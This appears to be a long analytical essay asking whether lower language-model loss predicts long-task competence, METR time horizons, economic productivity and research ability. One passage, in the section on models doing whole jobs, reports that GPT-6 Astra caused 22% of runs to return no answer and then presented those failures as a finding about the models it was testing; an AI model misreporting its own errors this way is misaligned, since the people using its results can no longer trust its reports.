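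"No limit" means that the formula allows a difference of 100 percentage points or more. This happens after 8 tokens at Chinchilla's loss and after about 230 at the forecasters' target. Guaranteeing that a model's success rate on a 10,000-token task is within 10 percentage points of people's requires a reducible loss of 0.000002 nats. Under the Chinchilla law, reaching that loss would take about 10^57 FLOP, compared with 10^33 for the forecasters' target.

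The inequality describes the worst case, and a model whose remaining loss is mostly harmless will do much better. But a model can also meet the forecasters' target and still fail almost every time. Suppose that people never make fatal errors and that a model makes at least one in 99% of its 10,000-token papers. Those errors add only 4.6 nats to the divergence for a whole paper, and the target allows 88. The model could therefore meet the target even if small differences in style made up the other 95% of the allowed divergence.

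The Direct Approach doesn't rule this out. An ideal judge would need about 200 tokens to recognise the model's text, and the figure rises to 10,000 only because the paper multiplies it by an assumed slowdown factor of 50. That factor doesn't prevent failures caused by mistakes that readers overlook, since a program with a hidden bug fails however long a reviewer takes to find the bug.

### When length doesn't matter

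Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the pessimistic result about imitation depends on how the program learns. The classical analysis counts how often the program picks a different action from the expert. Language models train on the usual logarithmic loss instead, and for this method Foster and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with high probability

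shortfall in reward ≤ constant × R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the largest total reward for a task, n is now the number of complete demonstrations, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If a task simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof compares whole demonstrations. With n demonstrations, the total difference between learner and expert is at most about log(number of policies)/n, however long each demonstration is. Longer demonstrations spread this total over more steps, so the loss per token is lower, which offsets the greater length.

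A forecaster who fixes the loss per token and then considers increasingly long tasks doesn't get this benefit. If the expert always acts the same way, the chance that the model deviates at all is at most the total reducible loss. Keeping that chance below 10% over 10,000 tokens requires a reducible loss of 0.00001 nats per token. This is five times what Pinsker's inequality allows, but still almost 900 times lower than the forecasters' target.

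The result also assumes that some choice of parameters would let the learner match the expert exactly. This condition fails for real language models, since the term A/N^α in the Chinchilla law measures how far a model of limited size falls short of an exact match. The result further assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, which transformers do.

Human writers also vary what they do. When the expert varies and success earns a single reward, the limit still doesn't depend on length, but halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step earns a separate reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length, whatever the method.

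Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall as a share of the reward stayed about the same or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. A simplified test with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

### Replies from the world, and facts outside the text

Some of the text in an agent's task comes from outside the model, such as a compiler's error messages or a customer's answers. These replies don't invalidate the mathematics, because the compiler follows the same rules whoever is typing and so adds nothing to the divergence. But the guarantee holds only if the model has a low loss on records of people working with that compiler. Web pages contain few such records, so a model could predict web pages very well and still predict a programmer's next command badly.

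The guarantee also fails if success depends on facts that the text doesn't contain. Suppose engineers write reports after testing which of two components has failed. Each component is the faulty one half the time, and the engineers name the right one 95% of the time. A model with no reducible loss writes reports with exactly the same distribution as the engineers' reports, so nobody could distinguish them by the text alone. But the model names the right component only half the time, because nothing earlier in the report indicates which one failed.

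The guess then affects the rest of the report. When an engineer names a component, that component is very likely at fault, so a model that predicts engineers' reports well will continue as if its guess were correct. It will write a repair plan and explain the symptoms with a confidence that would be reasonable only if someone had done the test.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem in 2021 and called it self-delusion. When a model learns from an expert who had information the model can't see, it will treat its own actions as evidence of that information. Their remedy is to treat those actions as interventions, so that choosing to write a component's name provides no information about which component failed. A model can learn this distinction from feedback on its own attempts, but not by getting better at predicting engineers' reports. Self-delusion can therefore remain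 even when the reducible loss is zero.

### Step accuracy and task length

LeCun's formula also has an optimistic reading. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps it can finish with a success rate of s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal:

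| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, even though progress on a single-step test appears to be ending. The log loss on the correct step falls by only 0.009 nats, so a large gain in task length needn't show up as a large fall in loss.

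Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. Larger models in the same family lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to be shrinking. The researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

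The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no wrong answers in the record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so the length of the record wasn't their main problem. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the record increased.

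It is reasonable for a text predictor to make more errors after earlier ones, because a page full of arithmetic errors in human writing usually continues with more of them. A model that predicts further errors will therefore have a lower loss on such text than one that predicts the errors will stop. Increasing model size didn't reduce this tendency. In this respect, better prediction of text may even make a model worse at long tasks.

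Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the record of earlier turns was right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, and because these models work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

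The formula also assumes that errors can't be corrected. Suppose a worker has to complete 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each. Without checks, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.004%. If a test catches 99% of the errors and the worker repeats each failed step until it passes, the chance rises to about 90%. The test's reliability then matters as much as the worker's, and the test may be software whose reliability doesn't depend on the model's loss.

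### Keeping track of a long text

A model working on a long task also has to use what it read or wrote much earlier. Few tokens depend on distant text, so forgetting it barely raises the average loss, even if the task depends on a forgotten detail, such as the unit of a measurement or the reason for abandoning an earlier plan.

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* directly compares the structure of long texts, using 100 stories from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and human books of matching lengths. Average text lengths range from about 35,000 to 600,000 characters. The study counts how often sequences of characters recur in each text and estimates how quickly the variety of sequences grows with sequence length. Slower growth suggests that the text keeps returning to established material.

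Average growth was nearly the same for human books of every length. For the models' stories, it increased from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and it was clearly higher in GPT-5's stories than in human books. Although the newer models write far longer and more fluent stories, they were further from human writing on this measure. On a cruder measure, the length of the longest repeated passage, GPT-5 was close to the human average.

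All four models had been post-trained, which can move a model's writing away from human text, so the result can't be attributed to their pretraining loss. The study also didn't test whether stories with more human-like repetition are better, or whether the models that write them are better at long tasks.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need, and the model usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model about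 six times on every task, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human completion time.

A long task in this sense must be a single piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

In 2025 METR found that the horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's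 GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough for it. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) expanded that set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others.

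*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

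METR's results also conflict with the idea that models fail through random slips at a constant rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, it would succeed about half the time on nearly every task of that length, and six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the outcome depends on what the task requires, which neither its length nor an average error rate measures.

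A time horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do any week of someone's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times were as unfamiliar with each task as a new employee would be. Models do worse on messier tasks. The November update added some work that depends on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

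*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures from real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR-scale horizons from scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large fits METR's warning that tidy tasks are easier for models than everyday work.

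### Lower loss or other training?

METR tests finished systems, so the time horizons it measures combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and the tools each system can use. Other evidence suggests that much of the growth in these horizons didn't come from pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that until early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's code fell by only about 0.022 a year. Over much of the same period, time horizons more than tripled every year.

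Loss per token can barely change while the length of task a model can finish grows a lot. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens per task and makes a fatal error in half of its attempts. These errors account for about 0.000007 nats of loss per token. Halving the rate of fatal errors per token would double the length of task the agent can finish at the same success rate, but would lower the loss by only about 0.0000035 nats, far too little to see on a loss curve. Better pretraining could therefore have contributed a lot to longer task horizons even though the loss barely moved.

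Comparing systems built on the same base model gives clearer evidence. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and therefore a pretraining loss, but R1 had extensive reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. V3, answering directly, couldn't complete four, while R1 completed more than 100. Part of the difference comes from writing out the intermediate totals, since models without reasoning training also improved a great deal when the researchers let them do so.

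Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Sinha and colleagues note that success at this artificial task is necessary for long real-world work but far from sufficient.

Newsroom America also credits reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. METR's latest results fit this pattern, with long horizons on checkable tasks and poor results on judgment. But pretraining still matters, since the larger Qwen3 models lasted longer at the same simple task. A forecaster who knows only the base model's loss can't tell how long a task the finished system will complete.

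### The length of a paper and the length of the work

The Direct Approach measures length in tokens of finished text. In Barnett's example, the task is writing a good paper, which includes forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment and collecting data. Barnett argued that if the papers really are good, whatever produced them must have carried out the essential steps of research.

The number of tokens in a paper is a poor measure of how many steps the research took. An equation that took ten years to find may fit on one line, while a 10,000-token catalogue may consist of 200 descriptions that someone could write in any order. Papers also omit most failed attempts, so a model trained on them is trained on few examples of how researchers notice that an idea isn't working and what they try next.

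One alternative is to set k to the length of the work. Suppose a paper takes 2,000 hours. If a full record of the researcher's thoughts and actions had 10,000 tokens per hour, a little slower than speech, it would total 20 million tokens. With a slowdown factor of 50, the target falls from 0.0088 nats to 0.0000044, and the required compute rises from about 10^33 FLOP to 10^54.

That figure is surely too high for what research requires. A model that imitates the whole record has to reproduce the researcher's habits, digressions and particular mistakes, none of which it needs to get the result. Researchers also recover from errors. If a test on Tuesday reveals a mistake made on Monday, the researcher may lose only a day of work. A year of work with many such tests is closer to a series of shorter tasks than to one unbroken chain of 20 million tokens.

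Using the paper's length makes the target too easy if the research depends on long work that the paper leaves out, while using the length of the full record makes it too hard. The relevant length is somewhere between them and depends on how often researchers can reliably check their work, which can differ even between projects whose papers have the same number of tokens. A mathematician with a proof checker can test every line, while a researcher running a five-year medical trial may learn only at the end that the design was wrong.

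## Do models with lower loss do more economically useful work?

Newer models can do more paid work than older ones, and they usually predict text better. But almost no studies relate a model's loss to the value of the work it does. Researchers have instead related useful work to training compute, release dates or benchmark scores, none of which has a fixed relation to loss.

### What researchers use instead of loss

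Training compute is the closest substitute for loss because a scaling law can predict loss from it, but only for models trained in the same way. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, yet Chinchilla's reducible loss was nearly 20% lower. Better algorithms and data have since widened the differences in loss between models trained with similar compute.

A model's release date reflects everything that improved before it came out, including compute, algorithms, post-training and tools. Some of these improvements make a model more useful without changing the base model's loss. A forecaster who extends a trend over release dates assumes all these improvements will continue together at the same pace.

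A benchmark index combines many test scores into one number, on the assumption that the tests resemble the work and that one number is enough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. But Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering, so an employer who needed a programmer would do better with Fable.

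### Translators and model size

In the first experiment of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without AI, as a test of skill. Merali then randomly assigned them either one of 13 language models or no AI for five more texts. Participants earned a bonus for each translation that three experienced translators gave an average grade of at least 6 out of 7.

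Access to a model cut translators' average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per text, grades 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) higher, and 16.1% higher earnings per minute. The time saved per tenfold increase was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on the first text and 4.9% for those who had been fast.

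Because Merali assigned the models at random, differences between the translators don't explain the result. But the models differed in more than compute. If the larger ones also had better data or post-training, some of the effect comes from that.

Under the Chinchilla law, ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by about 30%. We could restate the result as 12% less time for every 30% fall in reducible loss, but only if we assume that all 13 models followed that law.

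Extending the trend is also risky, because the models covered only slightly more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The 12.3% comes from a straight-line fit, in which the time translators need falls by about 51 seconds per tenfold increase in compute. If that line continued to 10^33 FLOP, the earlier estimate for a model that could write a 10,000-token paper, translators would need zero time. Merali also fitted the logarithm of the time, which gives a saving of about 9% per tenfold increase. On that curve, translators using a 10^33 FLOP model would still need almost half as long as they did in the trial.

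### Consultants, analysts and managers

A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating contracts, analysing experiments and making slides. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the work at 5 or more out of 7. The study again included 13 models and a group without AI.

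Participants with a model earned $1.79 per minute, including bonuses, compared with $0.73 for those without. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later the model was released, and about 6% less for each tenfold increase in its training compute.

Merali used these two figures to separate the effect of compute from other progress. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models tested. At 6% per tenfold increase, that growth accounts for 4.8 percentage points of an annual gain of 8.3 points. The remaining 3.5 points include better algorithms and anything else that changed, such as users' growing skill. Merali reports the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithmic progress in one place, and as 58% and 42% in another.

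The difference between those versions is tiny compared with the statistical uncertainty. The estimated effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, which corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly a 16% saving to a 6% loss per tenfold increase in compute. The data are therefore compatible with compute explaining all of the annual gain or none of it.

The time savings also depended on the type of task. Time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on analysis and writing, but by 4.8% on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, a drop Merali couldn't distinguish from zero. Participants used a text chatbot with few tools, so this probably underestimates what current agents can do.

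For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had graders assess the models' own answers:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Change per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 3.52 | – |
| Participants with a model | About 4.35 | None detectable |
| Models alone | About 3.3 to more than 6 | +0.51 |

Participants improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Handing in the best model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Merali concludes that users limit how much a better model improves the finished work.

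Assisted work is a poor guide to automation. A model may become good enough to do a task alone without changing the quality of assisted work, and the time saved can't show that the worker was no longer needed. Quality did rise with compute in the translation trial, so whether better models improve assisted work may depend on the task or on how strong the models already are.

### Models doing the whole job

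Other researchers have tested models without a human worker, comparing a model's finished product with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that experienced professionals wrote from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses the work of Epoch AI's own staff.

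| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects with a median length of 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's | 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025; 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, averaging 7 hours | An expert who doesn't know which is which rates the model's work equal to or better than a professional's | 47.6% for the best model in 2025, on 220 of the tasks |
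| Epoch AI's test | 11 tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee's work | Leading models met 65% of requirements in October 2026 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the 41.3% figure and, in the same comparison, about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models had shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so in this case models with equal index scores were about equally successful at paid work.

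Part of the sixteenfold rise in 13 months may come from the all-or-nothing scoring, as with the exact-match tests discussed earlier. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a client rejects the work if any one fails. An agent that meets each requirement 83% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets each 96% of the time completes about 44%. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore produce a rise of this size. The rise would still matter a great deal to the client, who can use only complete work.

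In 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's prompts supply all the background a task needs, and many of its tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index includes game development, architecture and video, which were much harder for the agents of the time. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean a model could replace a freelancer.

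Both tests depend on human judgment. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94%, but agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

GDPval also gives a direct example of better work at the same pretraining loss. Patwardhan and colleagues found that many of GPT-5's failures were formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. They told the model to check its work by looking at images of the pages, gave it more access to the web and had it choose the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, and better prompting raised the model's win rate in comparisons by 5 percentage points.

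Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A human would have to notice that mistake before using any of the results, so work that meets 65% of the requirements saves less than 65% of the human's effort.

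*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two that then led Epoch AI's index. None met the standard for employees. The test covers only one organisation, and Hong and colleagues had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A benchmark that drops tasks once models can do them will understate how much work models have taken over.

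### Why nobody can plot this work against loss

To plot these results against loss, we would need the loss of each model's base version on the same text, but leading laboratories seldom publish it. We can't plot the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 on the same graph because their data and units differ. Skill at predicting OpenAI's code may also have little to do with skill at designing a building or editing a video.

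Outsiders can't measure a chatbot's loss by testing the product, because its answers don't include the probabilities needed to calculate it. Even with those probabilities, they would be measuring the loss of a post-trained model, and post-training can raise loss on web text while improving the model's work.

A study with open-weight models would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could measure the loss of several base models on the same recent text, give them identical post-training, and have professionals compare the models' work. This would test the first step of the forecast much more directly than Merali's trials, though only up to the ability of the best open models.

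### Adoption and profit

Business surveys measure outcomes further removed from loss. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the survey's 1,719 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% reported an effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

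Models could have kept improving despite that result. The 37% is a share of organisations, so it would stay the same if each of them gained ten times as much. Competition can also push firms to pass savings on to customers, which leaves the economy better off and the firms' profits unchanged. And the survey came out before Fable 5.2, so it can't reflect the latest results on the Remote Labor Index.

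Cost and reliability can keep a capable model out of use. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries a model, checks the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, while an attempt by a model costs $30 and checking it costs $40. Trying the model first saves money only if it succeeds more than 35% of the time. With a model that succeeds 21% of the time, the average project costs $228, and with one that succeeds 41.3% of the time, it costs $187. The second model succeeds almost twice as often but saves only 6% of the freelancer's price, because someone still has to check every attempt and redo most of them.

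For cheaper tasks, a model's price can determine whether it is worth using. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) states that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* also lists rising operating costs among the obstacles to higher returns.

Deployment takes time even when the price is acceptable. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan, who says the limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. A year earlier, 32% of respondents had expected AI to reduce their workforce, but only 14% of those at organisations using AI reported that it had contributed to a reduction. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and growth figures lagging indicators because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread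 through the economy.

### From loss to work, and from work to transformation

A model with low loss might still not transform the economy, for two reasons. The first is that predicting text well may not mean doing a task well. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is competent if its text is indistinguishable from human writing. The evidence from paid work doesn't test that assumption, because nobody has measured the loss of the models involved.

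Loss-based forecasts leave out the second gap, between doing tasks well and changing the economy. Epoch AI's interactive model has no term for the cost of running a trained AI, checking its work or reorganising companies around it. Its median date of 2029 is therefore an estimate of when someone could train a sufficiently capable model, and the transition that Karnofsky's definition requires could come much later.

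Merali tries to bridge the second gap with a standard formula from economics. The formula multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and the average saving in labour costs. For that saving, Merali uses the projected rise in productivity midway through the next decade, 175%, and gets a gain of about 20% for the US economy over ten years.

That figure looks higher than the formula supports. Workers who produce 2.75 times as much per hour cut the labour cost of each task by 64%, and putting 64% into the formula gives a gain of about 7%. Even 20% over a decade is less than 2% a year. But the calculation keeps the economy's set of tasks fixed and leaves out any acceleration of research, so it excludes the changes most likely to make AI transformative.

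## Would a perfect predictor of human text be able to do research?

Forecasts based on the Direct Approach assume that a model can do research if nobody can tell its research papers from a researcher's. The argument is that if the model's work had a defect that people's work lacks, such as proofs that fail at the last step, a judge who read enough papers could use that defect to identify the model. So if no judge can ever tell the two apart, the model has no such defect and is at least as competent as the people it imitates.

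Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the same assumption underlies Alan Turing's imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing admitted that the game might be too hard on machines, because a machine might think in its own way without passing for a person, just as a person pretending to be a machine would immediately be given away by slow, inaccurate arithmetic. But Turing argued that this objection wouldn't matter if a machine did play the game well.

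We can't observe other people's minds, so we infer them from what people do. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1992) argued in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* that if a lifetime of letters is enough to convince us that a pen-pal has a mind, it would be arbitrary to reject the same evidence from a machine. Harnad's conclusion is about minds, but the forecast depends only on competence, which is easier to establish from behaviour.

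### Which judge, and how much text?

Harnad required that no judge be able to tell a machine from a human, even over a lifetime, and he dismissed scoring machines by the percentage of judges they fooled as "numerology". A model with no reducible loss would meet this standard for text. It would give every text the same probability as the human source does, so reading more would not help even an ideal judge tell them apart.

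Forecasters accept a low reducible loss and a human judge. At their target of 0.0088 nats per token, an ideal judge would still recognise the model after about 200 tokens. Harnad's standard of lifelong correspondence is much harder to meet. Someone who writes a 500-token letter every day for 55 years writes about 10 million tokens. For an ideal judge to need that much text to recognise the model, the reducible loss would have to be about 0.0000002 nats per token. Reaching that loss would take more than 10^63 FLOP, compared with 10^33 for the forecasters' target.

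An ideal judge would detect any difference between the model's text and human text, but a human judge might miss one that is a serious defect. The forecast therefore also depends on human judges noticing the defects that matter for research.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that a rigorous Turing test is too hard to be useful, because only something with a human body and a human life could pass it. French compares it to a test of strength that uses a 25-tonne rock, where passing would prove that someone is strong but nobody will ever pass.

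### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but the product comes first on the page, so a model has to factor it to predict what follows. No published method can do this in a practical time if the primes are large enough.

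Yudkowsky similarly argues that predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing that person very well, even though the person makes it without trying. An actress can convincingly play a bad chess player without being bad at chess.

Yudkowsky also paraphrases a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. For example, the results section of a paper depends on how the experiment turned out, and a news report depends on the day's events.

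A predictor with no reducible loss must work out whatever the earlier text implies, however hard the calculation, but it doesn't have to know what the text leaves open. If a text gives the product of two primes and then their values, the predictor has to find the primes, because the product determines them. The introduction to a paper often doesn't determine the result of the experiment, and then the predictor only needs to give each possible result the right probability.

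A model can also reach a low loss without doing the hard calculations. If it can't factor a 600-digit product of two primes of equal length, its loss on the line that gives the factors is about 700 nats. A model that predicted everything else perfectly could still meet the forecasters' target with one such line every 80,000 tokens, and real text contains far fewer.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that training continues to reward better prediction after a model passes human level. Some objected that knowing the best possible loss doesn't help much in predicting what a particular model will learn. A model with limited capacity will learn whatever lowers its loss most for the capacity used, and copying a person's mistaken reasoning may take less capacity than understanding why it is mistaken. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats the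 argument that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. That argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that a model will pass human level at any particular loss.

### Writing up an experiment that never happened

Research papers report results and leave out most of the work that produced them. Turing's game also relies on text alone, so the machine can boast about its abilities, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". In Harnad's example, someone encloses a flower with a letter to a machine pen-pal. The machine couldn't name the flower's colour, or even know about the flower unless the letter mentioned it. He therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the machine also has to act in the world as people do.

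*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what an AI scientist should be able to do: come up with hypotheses, choose experiments that could distinguish between them, carry out the experiments and revise its beliefs. A text predictor can describe these steps without doing them.

Suppose researchers test 100 new drugs, find that 20 work, and publish every result. A model that knows nothing about the individual drugs could write a paper on each one and report success in 20 of them. Its papers would report the right number of successes, so nobody could tell from the text that a model wrote them. But on average, only 4 of the 20 drugs it reported as successes would work.

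As with the football match discussed earlier, the model's reducible loss is zero when measured by a judge who knows only the existing text, but about 0.5 nats per drug when measured by one who knows which drugs work. To remove that loss, the model would have to predict perfectly the results of trials that nobody had run. A model that could do this could do research without a laboratory, but training on existing text could produce one only if the text already implied the answers.

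Barnett replies that good, non-fraudulent papers must come from a process that does the essential steps of research. This reply works if the judge can check whether the papers are genuine. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, and their programming example includes checking that the code compiles. A judge with a laboratory could repeat the drug trials and catch fabricated results. But then the forecast can't rely on loss, because loss measures only differences in the text.

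A better reply is to let the model run experiments, so that it has to supply only the reasoning and not the data. Barnett said he mainly wanted to forecast this reasoning, and that science might require much more. The objection is also weak for mathematics, where the paper usually contains the whole proof.

There is evidence that serious defects in experimental work are hard to detect from the text alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in the methods of two automated research systems. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would score about 50%. With the records of how the systems did the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

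### Papers that go beyond earlier papers

An important paper contains something no earlier paper did, so a model that matches the distribution of past papers might only restate what people already know. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere asked whether the relevant texts include ones that people haven't written yet, which no model has in its training data.

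Barnett called this a good point. He replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, not how well it copies its training data. He added that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems. But unlike a new poem, a new scientific claim has to be true.

A stronger reply is that past papers also went beyond earlier work. A model that learns to predict the papers of 2010 from earlier ones has to learn something about how researchers make progress. Developers can test whether a model has learned this by measuring its loss on papers published after its training.

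Breakthroughs are so rare that they barely affect the loss. Suppose one in 10,000 human papers is a breakthrough, but only one in a million of a model's papers is. If the model's papers are otherwise perfect imitations, this difference adds about 0.0004 nats per paper, while the forecasters' target allows 88 nats. Even an ideal judge would have to read almost 5,000 papers to identify the model, although it makes breakthroughs at one hundredth of the human rate.

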